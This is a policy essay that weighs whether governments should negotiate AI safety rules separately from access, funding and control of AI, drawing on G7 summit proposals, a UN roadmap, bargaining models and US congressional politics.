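Governments could agree on AI safety rules first and argue about money later, as the Kigali negotiators did. Under this strategy of separation, they would keep safety texts narrow and technical so that disputes over models, taxes and computing power couldn't block them. The alternative is issue linkage, in which governments negotiate over safety and gains together, and a country that accepts a safety rule also gets access to models, money or a share in control.

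### The two arguments

The case for separation depends on three claims:

1. Some safety rules help nearly every government and barely affect who profits from AI.
2. Negotiators can write those rules without first settling disputes over the profits.
3. A government that is losing such a dispute will sign anyway.

Four of the G7 governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June still signed the Paris Declaration later, which is decent evidence for the third claim. The second claim is weaker, because even a common test method favours whoever wrote the first draft.

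The usual objection to a narrow agreement is that it leaves out states with nothing to gain from it. A country with no frontier company and no testing laboratory, for example, has little use for a shared way of testing frontier models. Its absence is a problem if it has large data centres and cheap electricity, because a developer could train a model there that the members' rules forbid. Most small countries do no harm by staying out, and they benefit from safer models whether they sign or not.

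The United States, whose companies would carry most of the duties, may have the least to gain from safety rules. The day before AI executives met the G7 leaders at Evian, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, suggested that the executives could tell Trump that the country can't keep its networks safe or stay ahead of China without its G7 partners. But if Washington has to bargain for that help, safety rules are no longer separate from the question of shared gains.

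Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) objects that purely technical standards would spare companies from facing different rules in every country while "giving governments cover to appear to be doing something". It calls for enforceable standards that also cover competition and access to computing power. As a precedent, it cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering and which blacklists countries that don't comply. The argument for enforcement seems right whether the rules are narrow or broad, but adding competition policy would give the companies, and probably Washington, more to object to.

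Linkage needs four claims to hold:

1. A safety rule needs the cooperation of some countries that gain too little from the rule alone.
2. Other members have something those countries want.
3. They can promise it in a believable way.
4. Adding it to the talks settles more disputes than it starts.

Critics mostly object to tying all the subjects into a single package, because a dispute over any one of them can stop the rest. Suppose a safety text has an 80% chance of passing, and negotiators tie it to three other subjects with the same chance. If the four outcomes are independent and the package needs all of them, it has only a 41% chance of passing. The Pandemic Agreement is held up in this way by its annex.

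Supporters of linking can answer that the outcomes aren't independent, because a government may accept the safety rule only if access comes with it. If linking raised the chance of agreement on each subject to 95%, the package would pass 81% of the time, slightly more often than the safety text alone. Whether linking helps therefore depends largely on how much each concession increases the other side's willingness to agree, which outsiders can rarely measure beforehand.

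### How the instruments would work

The most direct trade is access to models in return for common tests. The host state would promise that its companies can keep selling their best models to members. Members would require the agreed tests before a model goes on sale, protect the models from theft, and accept results from approved laboratories without adding tests of their own. The host's promise is worth little if it can repeat what happened in June, when Anthropic's models became unavailable almost at once. Requiring notice before any cut-off, for example 90 days, would help. There would be an exception for a model that is already causing harm, though Washington would be tempted to interpret it broadly.

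Like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, an evaluation fund would pay the extra cost of taking part. If a national laboratory cost $10 million a year, laboratories for 40 countries would cost $400 million a year. Eight regional laboratories at $20 million each would cost $160 million, and could more easily hire the few people who can do this work. But the fund would do little to persuade a government that wants its own frontier AI, because a laboratory would only let it check other people's models.

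AI developers could also commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, as proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose a company promised a fifth of its profits above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has earned. Companies risk little by promising now because nobody knows which developer, if any, will become that rich. That uncertainty also means no finance minister can plan a budget around the money. A company that did pass the threshold could afford a long legal fight to avoid paying.

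In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests taxing AI companies to pay for income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. But the essay is mainly about American policy, and an American tax would presumably support Americans.

Rules can also spare latecomers by tying duties to what a model can do. A country without a frontier developer could sign today and have almost no duties until it had one. Under a similar proposal from Amodei, only models above a threshold of computing power would need outside tests, which would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Today's leaders would bear the cost, which they can afford. An ambitious follower might be less pleased, since the duties would begin just as its own company caught up. Computing power is also a crude measure of what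 a model can do, because developers keep learning to do more with less of it.

Review and expiry clauses reduce what a side loses by conceding now. In the earlier example, two blocs need a common standard, worth 4 a year to the winner and 2 to the side that gives in. If the standard is permanent and the discount rate is 10%, the expected standoff lasts five years. If the standard lapses after three years, the winner's advantage is shorter, and the expected first standoff falls to about 16 months. But the blocs then have to fight over every renewal. They spend about 30% of the time without a common standard, and on average neither ends up better off than with a permanent one.

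Agreeing in advance on when each standard will apply works better. Suppose standards A and B alternate every three years. The bloc that goes first gets 4 a year and then 2, which at that discount rate is worth as much as a steady 3.15 a year, while the other bloc's sequence is worth 2.85. Because going first is worth so little more, the expected delay falls to about six months. Alternating between two test standards would make sense only if switching were easy, but governments could rotate a committee's chair or the laboratory that leads the testing with almost no difficulty. A review with no deadline helps much less, because the side that likes the existing terms can refuse every change.

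### What the AI companies proposed at Evian

At a closed lunch on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked G7 leaders for common standards under American leadership. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, while excluding China, according to a CNBC source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). He also proposed joint work on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

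Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and analyse capabilities and risks impartially. Two weeks later he added in the Financial Times that the forum would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This condition ties access to AI to compliance with safety rules. He gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of his models, and the comparison fits because the agency has promoted peaceful nuclear technology as well as inspecting it since 1957. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the comparison breaks down over inspection, because outsiders see much less of what happens when a company trains a model than inspectors can see by walking through an enrichment plant.

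OpenAI also supports keeping safety rules separate from shared gains. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an effort to create a shared technical language so that national and international institutions can trust each other's work, which doesn't require anyone to promise to share a model.

The companies had plenty to gain. Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, noted that two of the three were heading for large share listings and that all three wanted stability while selling to G7 governments. Anthropic was also in the middle of the export-control dispute, so a promise of structured access would have given it back its foreign customers. Its interest in keeping chips from China is partly commercial and partly strategic. It has written that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". These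 interests don't make the proposals bad, and a deal that rewards companies for accepting outside testing may be the only kind they would support for long.

The governments in the discussions also wanted access to frontier models. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democracies needed these models to protect their critical infrastructure. India has since signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration. Among the democracies, it may be the likeliest case of a government linking safety rules to shared gains, though it could have had other reasons for not signing.

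The plan's largest gap is that it excludes China. Fudan University, in Shanghai, summarised Amodei's essay as proposing a coalition of the United States and its allies that would share AI supplies and tighten controls on chip exports. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely leaves out the institutional lesson of the nuclear age, when rivals negotiated with each other. Access can persuade Canada or India to accept common tests, but not China, which would get none.

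By September, Amodei had a more definite plan for including rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democracies, and then an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept limits that leave it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. Threats are also a form of linkage, with the same risk that a second dispute ends the talks.

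### The New York roadmap

The most ambitious package is from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes that the UN's new forum produce a single "Roadmap" with six annexes. One would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Another would give poorer countries access to computing power, data and skills, with help from a voluntary trust fund. The others cover information integrity, AI in public administration, compatibility between national rules, and the division of work among international bodies.

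Supporters of a UN package argue that governments made progress on climate, migration and health only after gathering scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes. They also count 118 countries that take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. A UN package may be the only negotiation in which those countries have a seat.

The package would combine the easiest subject, a common evaluation framework that most governments can accept, with one of the hardest, information integrity. The annex on information integrity would set enforceable expectations for platforms during elections, which would reopen the transatlantic dispute over speech. If governments had to accept all six annexes together, that dispute could block the evaluation framework as well. Letting them accept annexes one at a time would limit the dispute to the information integrity annex.

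Another problem is that the UN gave the Dialogue no mandate to negotiate treaties and no new regular funding. Camelli and de Mooij propose a 24-month process that would end with a negotiated text before the General Assembly, which is much more than governments agreed to in 2025. Norway, which paid for the study, has no frontier AI company, signed the Call for Control, and would gain from a forum in which every state has a say. A research centre that specialises in the UN would also gain from such a forum.

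### A joint model as a fallback

Middle powers could also prepare a better fallback in case the talks fail. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by an Oxford institute, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call for countries with serious AI talent but too little computing power to build a frontier model together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the model could grow with their contribution, somewhat like the way member countries share the physics laboratory CERN.

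Bargaining theory explains why a joint model might matter even if it never became the world's best. Suppose an agreement on access and testing is worth a total of 6 units a year to the United States and a group of middle powers. Without it, the United States still gets 3 and the group gets nothing, so the agreement adds 3. A standard assumption is that the two sides split this gain evenly, which leaves the United States with 4.5 and the group with 1.5. If a joint model gave the group 1 a year without any agreement, the agreement would add only 2, and the United States would get 4 and the group 2. If the model gave the group 3, the two sides would have nothing to gain from agreeing.

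It is doubtful that the group can afford even the modest fallback. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. The memo emphasises talent, and counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties outside the United States and China. But a French researcher working in California would count towards the 87, and may prefer to stay there.

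The project would also run on American chips, as the memo concedes. Washington could therefore weaken the fallback by cutting off chips, as it did with the models, unless the members first built their own chip industry. The project would also add another frontier developer whose safety would need monitoring. The memo answers that its members would compete on reliability and responsible development. They may, but the memo also argues for moving quickly because latecomers will fall permanently behind, and the same reasoning makes other developers hurry.

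The 29 signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio, work for universities, institutes and campaign groups, many of them in countries that would fund the project and host its researchers. The memo came seven months before the June shutdown, which made its warning about dependence look much stronger.

### An agreement also has to pass at home

Each of these deals needs domestic support in every country that signs it. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, companies and voters at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that could win enough support in a leader's own country. If the US Congress would accept a testing rule of strictness 2 to 5, and the European Parliament one of 4 to 8, negotiators could agree on any rule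 from 4 to 5. If Congress's upper limit were 3, no rule would be acceptable to both.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything stricter. But if the other side's win-set is also small, there may be no agreement that both sides can ratify.

Putnam's main example supports linkage. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. Each promise had influential supporters at home who had not been able to win on their own, and the international deal helped them succeed. An AI package could work the same way if, for example, American companies lobbied for a testing rule because it came with access to foreign customers.

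American politics currently leaves the size of the win-set uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees in the House of Representatives had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier models that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

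| Bill | Who tests | Other main duty | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None formally |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a model's release | None |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on the pace of development | One member of the House |

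The FRONTIER Act shows how a dispute over a second issue, in this case whether federal rules should replace state laws, can change a bill's support. The first version, in July, had sponsors from both parties and aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September ARI (2026), a campaign group, joined other organisations in telling senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, does not formally support it. Hashim and colleagues report that he is still in talks with its Democratic sponsor, so the loss of his support may be temporary.

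Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the White House may not welcome any law they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so foreign governments should probably not expect the United States to ratify one on frontier AI soon.

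The US president can agree to an incident channel or a common test method without Congress, and can also loosen export controls. A deal that trades access to controlled technology for testing could therefore go ahead on executive authority alone. But the next president could withdraw that access, and companies or allies that had changed their plans because of it would have no law to rely on. An American contribution to an evaluation fund would need Congress to approve the money.

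### Leicht's case against agreements made in advance

*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay by Leicht apparently from 2025, argues that both strategies start too early. Leicht thinks countries have almost no incentive to agree before very powerful AI arrives, though many proposals assume a clever solution would satisfy everybody. The United States needs little from other countries on AI, both great powers would have to expose secrets to inspectors, and middle powers have no leverage. If middle powers did push for rules, the great powers might see this as an attempt to catch up, which is more or less what the Oxford blueprint proposes.

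Leicht also argues that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that each will change its mind during the years a treaty takes. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation, and when leaders realised how much was at stake, they reopened compromises their officials had reached on different grounds. He therefore expects agreements to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive", and wants experts to keep short, modular proposals ready to use as soon as a crisis hits.

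The texts signed since then support much of this. The New Delhi Declaration, signed before the incidents of summer 2026, imposed no safety duties, and the US–China incident channel, which came after them, was narrow.

He was less accurate about middle powers, whose governments he said cared less and knew less about AI than Washington and Beijing did. In 2026 Finland, Norway, France and Britain did much of the organising, and the Call and the Paris Declaration cover a preventive measure, testing before release. The evaluation network also finished its guidance during ordinary work, without a crisis summit. Still, an incident made the two declarations urgent, and neither binds a host state.

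The theory could become impossible to refute if every agreement made after an incident counts as reactive and every earlier one counts as too weak to matter. A fairer test would be whether a country that hosts frontier AI developers accepts a binding rule covering a harm that has not yet happened, such as mandatory testing of whether models can help people make biological weapons. Governments have not produced such a rule. Leicht's advice would still hold if they did, because a modular text that can survive the loss of half its clauses suits ordinary diplomacy as well as a crisis.

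### When each strategy is the better one

Keeping safety rules separate from shared gains is the better strategy when the countries whose cooperation matters already want the rule and would give up little by adopting it. Examples include contact points for urgent warnings, a common form for incident reports and shared testing methods. Tying these to computing power or taxes would only give somebody a reason to delay them. Separation also makes sense when time is short, or when a government can act without its legislature.

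Linking a safety rule to shared gains is worth the risk when a country whose participation is essential would refuse the rule alone. It also requires a benefit that the parties can divide, a promise that would survive a change of government, and few enough issues that a dispute over one is unlikely to block the whole agreement. Mandatory testing with the power to delay a release is the clearest candidate, because American companies would pay for it and want foreign customers in return. A limit on the pace of development would probably need linkage too, but a strategic lead is hard to divide, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to believe the other's promises about it.

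Governments can keep safety rules and shared gains separate at first and link them later. In a two-part Manchester Compact, for example, they could use the second part to link model access to the tests. This order puts countries without frontier companies at a disadvantage, so they would benefit from keeping something to bargain with. If they agree in the first part to recognise American test results unconditionally, they will give up one of the few things they could trade for access in the second. The states without nuclear weapons made a similar mistake when they gave up the power to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.
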